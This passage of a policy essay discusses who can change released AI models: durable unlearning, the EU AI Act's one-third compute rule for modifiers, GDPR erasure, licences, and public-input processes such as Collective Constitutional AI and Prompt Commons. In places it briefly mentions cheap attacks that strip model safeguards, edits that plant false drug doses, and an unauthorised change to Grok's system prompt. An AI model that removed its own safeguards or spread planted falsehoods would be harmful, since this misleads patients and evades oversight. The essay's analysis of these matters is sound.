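Fine-tuning runs the same calculation whether the person doing it wants to repair a model or misuse it. A defence that makes some knowledge hard to change therefore makes it hard for everyone to change. If a developer hardens a medical model against relearning about dangerous viruses, a hospital may be unable to train it on new vaccine guidance, because that guidance contains the same words and many of the same facts.

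Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that more persistent unlearning could suppress beneficial knowledge or hide where a model came from. A malicious modifier could also use it to remove safety behaviour, such as refusals, and make that behaviour hard for anyone else to restore.

Permanently teaching a model something false would be worse than permanently removing knowledge from it. Casper and colleagues discuss proposals to teach models false information about hazardous procedures, so that anyone who asks gets instructions that don't work. If the false information also affected the model's answers about legitimate chemistry, users would want to correct it, which would be harder the more durable the developer had made it.

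How much this matters depends on how much of the model a defence covers. A defence confined to a narrow subject should not interfere with a dose correction. Xiao and colleagues' nearly unchanged MMLU scores are encouraging, but MMLU measures what a model knows, not how easily it learns. A better test would give the hardened and original models the same legitimate correction and compare how many examples each needs. The conflict is mostly hypothetical for now, because current defences are too weak to stop anyone determined to change the model, including someone repairing it.

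Developers can keep more control by not releasing the whole model. In a split deployment, some layers run on the user's machine and the rest stay on the developer's server, where the developer can change or withdraw them. Hardware locking ties a model to approved machines. Casper and colleagues treat these as possible steps toward a full release and don't count them as open-weight releases, because users can't run the whole model independently. The clinics would get the developer's fixes automatically, but they would lose the protection against unwanted changes that made them choose an open-weight model.

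### The EU's one-third criterion

The law could instead make people responsible for the copies they alter. The AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, normally the organisation that develops it and places it on the EU market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model as a practical indicator of such a change.

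The Commission measures computing in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. For many language models it accepts the estimate

C ≈ 6PD

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 50 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would have taken about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The line for a modifier is then 10²⁴. To reach it with the same model, someone would have to train on another 3.3 trillion tokens.

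A low-rank update takes far less compute than this. If the clinics trained one on 10 million tokens, the formula would give 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 1/330,000 of the threshold. The actual figure would be even lower, because a low-rank update doesn't need gradients for the frozen weights. The European Commission confirms in its questions and answers on the guidelines that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

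The line can be much lower if the original developer keeps its training details secret. A modifier who doesn't know how many operations the original training took, and can't estimate it, has to use a third of a fixed threshold instead. For most general-purpose models the threshold is 10²³ operations, so the line is about 3.3 × 10²². In the example, secrecy would make the line 30 times lower. For models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the line is about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

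Communities that merge their work might together exceed the one-third threshold. The Commission's method for estimating computing includes the training behind any weights that a developer has combined. If seven contributors each used 5% of the original model's computing, each would be far below the threshold, but their merged model would seem to reach 35%. When a consortium has a model developed and places it on the market, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, though it decides case by case.

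A modifier who meets the criterion has mostly paperwork duties, which cover only the change and the new training data. If the model has systemic risk, however, the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties for such models, including safety evaluations and incident reports. The criterion determines who is responsible for a change, but it doesn't require anyone to install one.

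### Does computing measure the effect of a change?

Computing is a practical measure because a modifier can estimate it before training starts, with an allowed error of 30%, and doesn't need to test the model's behaviour. A threshold set relative to the original model also applies equally to large and small models, since a larger model needs more computing to learn the same data.

However, the one-third computing threshold is a poor guide to what a change does. Attacks that Casper and colleagues estimate cost tens of dollars can remove a model's safeguards, and a single ROME edit can put a false dose into a medical model. Both would use far less than a third of the computing used to train the original model. Conversely, a company could use 40% of the original computing to train the model on more text of the same kind and end up with one that behaves much as it did before.

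Developers can also make a model more capable without using much training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes techniques for doing this, which could let developers avoid the duties that a compute threshold triggers. One possible route is to train on a stronger model's answers. Under the Commission's rules for estimating compute, a developer must count the compute used to generate those answers if they aren't public, but not the compute used to train the stronger model.

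The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for capability, and its underlying test is still whether the model has changed significantly, so a regulator could in principle act on a dangerous modification that used little compute. But modifiers will plan around the compute threshold, and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that the AI Act doesn't clearly define what a model is. Without knowing which parts belong to a model, it is hard to tell whether a change has modified it. For example, a learned prefix or a steering hook can change every answer without changing the weights.

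*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares ways to close such gaps. Regulating every modifier directly would be hard to enforce and could stifle useful work, since there are many modifiers and some know little about the underlying model. Original developers are better placed to take precautions, but they can't foresee every modification, and strict duties might push them to forbid harmless ones. The paper recommends voluntary guidance for both groups, some legal duties for original developers, and direct rules only for modifiers who can still raise risks to an unacceptable level. That approach seems to fit the clinics better than a rule based on computing alone, because it would depend on what their change could do.

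The one-third criterion seems not to have changed in 2026. In late August, the European Commission's page for the guidelines still had the 2025 text. The EU amended the AI Act in July, but the changes listed in Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* mainly concern high-risk systems and a ban on apps that create fake nude images, and none deals with downstream modifiers. Mondaq dates the guidelines to July 2026, apparently a mistake for 2025. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. In the US Congress, none of the three major proposals to regulate frontier AI had become law by December 4, 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) from the news site Transformer, so they don't yet settle who is responsible for a modified model.

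### What deletion rights require

A former patient who wants the clinics to remove their letters would rely on a different law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data in certain cases, for example if the organisation used the data unlawfully or relied on consent the person has since withdrawn. An exception may apply if the clinics have a legal duty to keep medical records, but that duty wouldn't by itself justify training a model on them.

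Erasing the letters from a training set is straightforward, but the right to erasure covers the model's weights only if they still hold personal data. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting someone's data out of it, on purpose or through ordinary questions, is insignificant. Regulators judge this case by case, and they can even order a developer that has used data unlawfully to delete the model.

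A developer that has passed personal data to others must tell them about an erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the developer made the data public, it must take reasonable steps, given the cost and available technology, to inform other organisations that are using the data. These duties require the developer to pass on the erasure request, but don't give it any power over the other copies. The hash filter once planned for Apertus would have been one way to pass on such requests.

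An organisation that runs its own copy has duties if it decides why and how the model processes personal data, so it can't simply refer the patient to the developer. Someone who runs a model at home for purely personal purposes is generally outside the GDPR. The clinics would have to deal with the request, and could do so by repeating their fine-tuning. A hospital that had downloaded their model would lack the training data, but it could install a filter, switch to a newly trained version or stop using the model. If it was unlawful for the weights to contain the data, a regulator might not accept the filter.

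Under the Commission's AI Act guidelines, providers of models already on the market before August 2, 2025 don't have to retrain or unlearn where that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, as long as they disclose and justify the gap. The guidelines apply only to the AI Act, so providers can't use them as a defence against a GDPR request.

### What a licence can require

A developer can release a model on terms that require users to install updates. The licence for Stable Diffusion, an image model released in 2022, said users must make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. Most terms require less. Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence, requires anyone who passes on altered files to mark them as changed. This helps the next holder know what they are getting, but it doesn't update old copies.

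A strict update clause could disqualify a developer from the EU AI Act's open-source exemption. The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. The exemption applies only if the licence lets people use, alter and redistribute the model freely. The European Commission accepts licences that require users to credit the author or to share altered versions on the same terms, but it rejects those that forbid commercial use or require companies with many users to get extra permission.

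The Commission also allows proportionate restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety or fundamental rights. A ban on using a version known to recommend dangerous doses for prescribing might qualify. A duty to install every update probably would not, because it would limit people's freedom to use and alter the model even when an update had nothing to do with safety.

A licence that requires sharing may help repairs more than one that requires updating. If a hospital fixes a fault in a model and distributes its version, a sharing licence can oblige it to give others the same rights to use and change the fix. This duty applies only when the hospital distributes the model, so it can keep a fix private if the fix stays on its own servers.

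To enforce any of these terms, the developer first has to find the copy. Lineage tracing can help identify published descendants, but not a model that runs inside a hospital. Hosting sites can take down files that break their rules, though Casper and colleagues report that sites such as Hugging Face struggle to find such files among so many models. Most of these licences also rest on copyright, and it is unsettled how far copyright protects a file of weights. A developer that wants hospitals to install a dose correction will probably reach more of them by making the correction easy to test and undo than by threatening to end their licence.

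## Who decides which changes are made?

A hospital that has downloaded the clinics' model can ignore the clinics' next correction, but its nurses and patients get whatever version the hospital runs. Like them, most people affected by a model have no copy of it and can't change the one they use.

People's influence over changes to a released model depends on who holds five separate powers: proposing a change, approving it, applying it to the running system, reversing it if it goes wrong, and taking a copy of the model to change instead if they dislike the result. The table shows who usually holds each power under four arrangements.

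| Power | Company control | Consultation | Community rule | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | Staff, though outsiders may comment | Staff, drawing on what the public tells them | Members | The fork's owner |
| Approve | The company | The company | Members, or maintainers under agreed rules | The fork's owner |
| Apply | The company | The company | Whoever runs the system, possibly an outsider | The fork's owner, on that copy only |
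| Reverse | The company | The company | Whoever runs the system, sometimes at members' demand | The fork's owner, on that copy only |
| Leave with a copy | Anyone, if the weights are open | Anyone, if the weights are open | Members can take the rules, and the model if its weights are open | Anyone, if the fork's weights are open |

Consultation differs from company control only in the first row. It can still change a model, but only if the company agrees.

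### An unauthorised change to Grok

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The term refers to a widely disputed claim about attacks on white farmers. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* mentions one question about a baseball player's salary and another about how often HBO had renamed its streaming service.

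According to xAI's statement, which the news site VentureBeat reprinted, someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning and bypassed the company's review process. This person could apply a change without the power to approve it. xAI did not name the person or explain how the review had failed. It promised extra checks and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also said it would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change.

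A similar incident had happened three months earlier. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that an employee had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users could already see Grok's prompts, and xAI removed the instruction after some users pointed it out. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, said the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation, but also that "the system is working as it should". The system had allowed users to detect the bad change but had not stopped one employee from making it, and it failed in the same way in May.

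The public record of the prompts soon turned out to be incomplete. In July 2025, Grok produced antisemitic replies, and xAI blamed a prompt that described the bot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out that these words were missing from the published history. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison urged the company to automate it. A few days later, xAI changed the prompts again and this time published the edits. In *xAI*, Willison (2025) quotes one that told Grok not to take its opinions from the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

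xAI kept publishing Grok's prompts until about November 2025, when Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) still credited it with regular releases. It seems to have stopped soon afterwards. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an automatic listing from around May 2026, marked the collection as inactive, with no updates for six months. Any changes xAI made to Grok's prompts during that time did not appear in the public copy. Renée DiResta, in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, had welcomed the plan to publish the prompts in 2025 but warned that it might be "transparency theater that ends quickly".

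It is also unclear whether a comment on GitHub ever led xAI to change one of Grok's prompts. Users got a prompt change reversed in February by posting on X, before the GitHub collection existed. Even if the collection had been complete, readers could not have checked that Grok was running the published text, because only xAI could see what its servers were using.

Most companies publish less than xAI did. Of the eight that the Future of Life Institute compared, only xAI and Anthropic published their main system prompts. Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, but they don't apply to businesses that use Claude through its programming interface, and the published text leaves out the descriptions of the tools that the model can use. Under the EU's code of practice for AI developers, companies that sign its safety chapter must include the system prompt in a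 report on each model, which a regulator can inspect but the public can't.

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company's models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. Dozens of people have written parts of it. This process should make it harder for one employee to change the rules alone, although everyone involved works for OpenAI.

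However, even if a member of the public persuades OpenAI to change a sentence in the Spec, the models may change later or not at all. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and it acknowledges that training can lag behind the text or teach a model something that contradicts it.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, invited members of the public to write the principles for a model. Anthropic already trained its models with a "constitution", a list of principles. The model compares possible answers against these principles, and the developer trains it towards those that fit better. CIP's *Community Models* describes the experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, as a deliberative process with a representative sample of the US public.

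About 1,000 Americans took part through Polis, an online tool where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed irrelevant and duplicate statements, kept those with broad support across groups of like-minded voters, and reworded them for training. Roughly half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in the one Anthropic's staff had written.

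Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and human judges found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias across nine social categories, such as age and disability.

This comparison tested the principles, not the process that produced them. If Anthropic's staff had written the same sentences themselves, the model would presumably have learned the same behaviour. The result therefore shows that involving the public need not make a model worse, but the reason for involving them has to be something else, such as fairness to the people affected.

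Anthropic also kept the power to decide what to do with the result. For its Claude 3 models, released in 2024, it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for the rights of disabled people, to its existing constitution. It didn't replace its own model with the experimental one.

### OpenAI's survey of August 2025

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey that asked the public about particular answers instead of general principles. It included about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and gave their reasons. Everyone had to be able to read English, but they could give their reasons in their own language.

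OpenAI then gave the Model Spec to a reasoning model and asked it to rank the same answers according to those existing rules. The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The largest disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. The Spec leaves room for interpretation, so a different ranker could have read it differently. OpenAI also notes that its ranker had been trained on data about human preferences, which may have influenced its choices. That could have made the Spec look closer to public opinion than it was.

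The company tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested new wording and tested whether it brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. Only the researcher noticed that participants would want a model to recognize an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but a researcher can't read responses from a million people.

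OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the survey, and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) give the same account of the main ones:

| Proposal | Decision | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whichever politician or party it concerns | Adopted | This clarified an existing rule |
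| Allow political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused | It could enable individual targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It needed more research and safeguards |

In these examples, OpenAI accepted a clarification and held back the two larger changes. That fits its stated policy, under which public input is less likely to change a rule that has more authority. OpenAI didn't take the final proposals back to the participants, so it doesn't know whether they would have recognised the proposals as their own. It did publish its reasons for not making the larger changes, so critics can dispute them.

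OpenAI had already run pilot studies with around 1,000 people, which led to some changes, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* from February 2025. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) describe a January 2026 follow-up to the survey in *CoVal*. They published around 15,000 criteria that the survey's participants had written or rated, each describing something a good answer to a particular prompt should do or avoid. They then asked 982 people, including 685 from the original survey, to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. The follow-up was designed to measure and explain disagreement, and its participants did not vote on rules. OpenAI's March 2026 account of the Model Spec lists public feedback as one source of changes, alongside internal problems, new safety policies and new products.

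### Communities that wrote their own rules

After the experiment with Anthropic, CIP built a version of the process that any group could use without a developer's permission. Members submit principles and vote on them through Polis. The resulting constitution guides a model without changing its weights. For each question, the model checks which principles apply, drafts an answer, compares the draft with the constitution and revises it before showing it to the user.

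CIP describes trials with three communities. Sri Lankan journalists wanted a model that could explain technology policy in Sinhala, Tamil and English, using local examples. Nigerian digital influencers wanted help with ethical questions about privacy, misinformation and cultural respect, and asked for local solutions before outside ones. The third community, the Second Life Project, was made up of people rebuilding their lives after long prison sentences.

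The last group's constitution contains the best evidence that a community can know something a developer doesn't. Therapists employed by parole departments can pass on what they hear to parole agents, so a chatbot could put a former prisoner at risk by giving the usually sensible advice to see a therapist about stress. Under the group's rules, the model should recommend legal counsel ahead of a parole officer. CIP thinks a panel of outside experts would probably not have identified this need.

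All three communities finished a constitution and received a working model, but few members kept using it. One reason, according to CIP, is that the models were personal assistants. Someone who wants a different answer from a personal assistant can write a different prompt without persuading anyone else. Members also found it easier to agree on values such as respect than to describe what a model should do differently. CIP now suggests starting with questions that existing models get wrong, and using the method where an institution chooses one system for everybody, as a school district might with an AI tutor.

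The low use of the constitutions suggests that a community's enthusiasm for writing rules doesn't reliably predict whether anyone will stay to revise them. The same problem affects models on Hugging Face, where most discussion ends within weeks. Low use doesn't show that the constitutions were bad, and CIP gives no measurements of whether they improved the answers.

### Measuring agreement across groups

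A simple majority vote can produce a constitution that a small group strongly opposes. CIP therefore uses a method called group-aware consensus. Software first sorts members into groups according to how they have voted, then looks for principles that have high support in every group. Polis scores a principle by multiplying the shares of each group that agree with it:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the share of the first group that supports the principle, and n is the number of groups. The software adjusts each share slightly when few people have voted. The table shows three possible rules in a community with one group of 900 people and another of 100.

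| Rule | Support among the 900 | Support among the 100 | Overall support | Product score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 83% | 0.18 |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| C | 100% | 50% | 95% | 0.50 |

Rule A would win a straight vote, with 830 supporters to rule B's 700. But rule A's product score is much lower than rule B's because four-fifths of the small group reject rule A.

Rule C shows a weakness of the formula. It scores slightly higher than rule B, even though half of the small group opposes it, because the large group supports it unanimously. A community could prevent this by requiring a minimum level of support in each group. The score also falls as the number of groups rises. A rule with 70% support in each of five groups scores only 0.17, less than rule A does with two, so a fixed pass mark would become stricter whenever the software found another group.

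### Prompt Commons

When a city uses a language model to summarise residents' complaints or draft planning advice, a staff member or contractor usually writes the prompts. In *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons*, Mushkani (2026) argues that such prompts are a form of policy, because changing them can change the model's recommendations even when the weights stay the same. The paper instead proposes Prompt Commons, a public collection of prompts, each with a version number and a record of its author and the value it is meant to promote. Anyone who wants to change a prompt submits a proposal, and the maintainers record their reasons when they accept it.

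The collection can operate under three sets of rules. In the open version, any registered contributor can add prompts, and maintainers remove only spam and unsafe material. In the curated version, a maintainer must review each proposal against a public checklist, and each release must include prompts from a minimum range of groups and places. The third version adds a veto that lets organisations representing particular groups quarantine a prompt, which blocks its release until a review with a deadline accepts, changes or rejects it.

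Mushkani tried the idea in Montréal with local organisations, including groups for disabled people, immigrants and older residents. Participants wrote 443 prompts, and automated rewording and other processing expanded these to 3,317. A language model then answered 50 short planning questions that each involved a trade-off, such as between parking and cycling. Twelve people, two from each of six groups, rated on a seven-point scale how acceptable the answers were for their group.

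| Measure | One person's prompt | Open | Curated | With a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that proposed a compromise | 24% | 48–52% | 48–52% | 48–52% |
| Average acceptability, out of 7 | 4.35 | – | 4.92 | 5.48 |
| Hours to deal with a harmful output, simulated | – | 30.5 | 11.8 | 5.6 |

The first row is weak evidence for shared rules. *Prompt Commons* (Mushkani, 2025), an earlier paper on the same pilot, describes the comparison prompt as strong and opinionated, so it would lead to fewer compromises. Also, the open method, which used one contributor's prompt chosen at random, did about as well as the methods with more rules. The increase from 12 compromises in 50 answers to about 25 may therefore show only that an ordinary prompt is less one-sided than an opinionated one.

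The acceptability scores are more encouraging, because they rose when the veto was introduced. The six groups' scores were also closer together with curated prompts than with the single prompt. But two people can't speak for all of a city's disabled residents, or for all its older ones. The repair times come from an invented list of 50 incidents for each set of rules and depend on assumptions about how the staff would work. Mushkani calls this part a stress test of the procedure and doesn't claim that a real city would respond as quickly.

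Even under these rules, residents wouldn't hold all five powers. Under the 2025 paper's proposal, the city would recognise the collection as an "advisory asset", so officials would still choose whether to use it. Contributors could respond to misuse with a "prompt strike", temporarily withdrawing their prompts in protest. This would give them some bargaining power if the city's system depended on the prompts, but a city that had kept copies could presumably go on using them, especially as the recommended licence allows anyone to reuse them with credit.

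### Legitimacy, expertise and speed

The main argument for giving the public more power is that people should have some control over rules that affect them. OpenAI accepts part of this argument, since it introduced its survey by saying that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. But it then decided alone which of the resulting changes to make.

OpenAI's defence is that the participants compared individual answers, so they couldn't see some risks that appear only at scale. One message written to appeal to a particular voter may look harmless, but ten million of them could distort an election. This is a good reason to have experts review public proposals, but not a reason for all of those experts to work for OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in what its models are allowed to do. An independent panel could weigh the same risks if OpenAI gave it the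 necessary information.

How much weight expertise deserves depends on the kind of change. The clinics shouldn't vote on the maximum dose of a drug, because the regulator has already set it and a majority could be wrong. But nurses should have a say in whether the model states the dose or sends staff to the formulary, because the choice affects their work and they know better than a developer which answer would slow them down. The people affected were also the experts in the case of the former prisoners' rule about parole officers.

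A small group with clear authority can make urgent changes more easily. OpenAI couldn't have surveyed 1,000 people before its Sunday-night change to GPT-4o's prompt. But letting people act quickly also carries risks, as when one person changed Grok's prompt at 3:15 in the morning. A community could let a duty engineer return to an approved version at any time but require a second person's approval for anything new. The old version may have faults, but people have already examined it. Approval for a new emergency instruction could expire after a few days unless the community confirmed it.

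Members also need a way to check that the operator has carried out their decision. If a constitution requires "respectful" answers, the operator can say that almost any model complies. A set of test questions with acceptable and unacceptable answers is harder to evade. If the hospital had agreed not to install a model that failed the nurses' tests, the nurses would share the power to approve changes, even though they couldn't alter the model's weights themselves.

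### Minority vetoes and organised groups

A veto protects people a majority might overlook or outvote. In Montréal, the words "LGBTQ+" and "Indigenous" each appeared in about 1% of the prompts, so a model that followed the most common concerns would seldom have reflected those groups' concerns.

But as more groups hold a veto, fewer changes are likely to pass. If each organisation independently objects to 10% of changes, a given change has a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of passing with six organisations and a 12% chance with 20. And if an organisation vetoed the clinics' dose correction because it objected to the wording rather than the dose, patients would continue to get the old dose.

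The quarantine in Prompt Commons limits this problem because it forces a review without deciding the outcome. The 2025 paper sets a 72-hour target for appeals. However, the protection depends on who the reviewers are. If the majority that wrote the prompt also conducts the review, it can overrule the minority a few days later. Choosing some reviewers from outside both groups would help.

Organised groups can take control of a process that is open to everyone by turning up to every discussion while other people lose interest, until the few contributors who remain make all the decisions. Mushkani suggests quotas, rotating seats for maintainers and published figures on who takes part. But quotas require someone to decide which groups count and who represents them, and an association may speak only for its most active members.

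Group-aware consensus can also be open to manipulation. Under rule B, with 70% support in both groups, one person in the group of 100 who switches from yes to no lowers the score nine times as much as one person in the group of 900. If ten members of the small group switch, the score falls from 0.49 to 0.42. Because the software forms groups from voting patterns, people who coordinate their votes might get it to treat them as a separate group. They could then block any principle by rejecting it together, which 100 people in a community of 1,000 could rarely do in a simple majority vote.

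Inviting a representative sample protects against organised groups better than asking for volunteers, since such a group can't easily arrange to be in the sample. Collective Constitutional AI had this advantage over comments on GitHub. But the organisers still have a lot of influence, because they choose the questions and decide which statements to remove. OpenAI also selected the prompts its participants saw. Publishing the discarded material would let outsiders check these choices, and OpenAI did release the data from its survey.

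### One shared model or several?

People could avoid many of these disputes by using different versions. OpenAI expects that no single set of behaviours will ever suit everyone, and has suggested it might eventually offer several sets of defaults. Mushkani's design would let neighbourhoods keep their own prompts and contribute some to a citywide collection.

The follow-up to OpenAI's survey gives some support to this approach. Hitzig and colleagues scored answers against the public's criteria. The scores matched an individual's preference between two answers only a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but they matched the crowd's combined ranking in about 75% of comparisons. A rule that fits the average opinion can therefore suit many individuals poorly, although some of the gap may come from people who ranked the answers carelessly.

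Combining everyone's views can also hide a disagreement. One prompt in the study asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to omit religious commentary, while others wanted it to explain the Islamic context. The shortened list of criteria, which keeps up to four popular and compatible ones for each prompt, includes neither. Two versions of the model could satisfy both sides, but a single model would have to either give one side an unwanted answer or infer from the conversation which kind the user wanted.

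However, each separate version needs its own tests, maintainers and corrections, and a small group may not have the money or people for this. Forking is also of little use to people without technical skills, or to patients who can't choose which model their hospital runs.

Some versions of a model affect people who never chose them. If a political campaign sets up a model to write personalised messages, the voters who receive them bear much of the risk. Letting the campaign have its own rules would settle the disagreement among the model's users by ignoring everyone else. For the same reason, a family can reasonably choose how blunt its own chatbot should be, but a landlord shouldn't be free to let a tenant-screening model discriminate.

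The clinics could share one set of weights and one list of maximum doses, which a pharmacist approves and every ward must use. Each ward could write its own system prompt to set how long answers should be, which language to use first and when to refer staff to the formulary. A ward that wanted a different maximum dose would have to ask the pharmacist.
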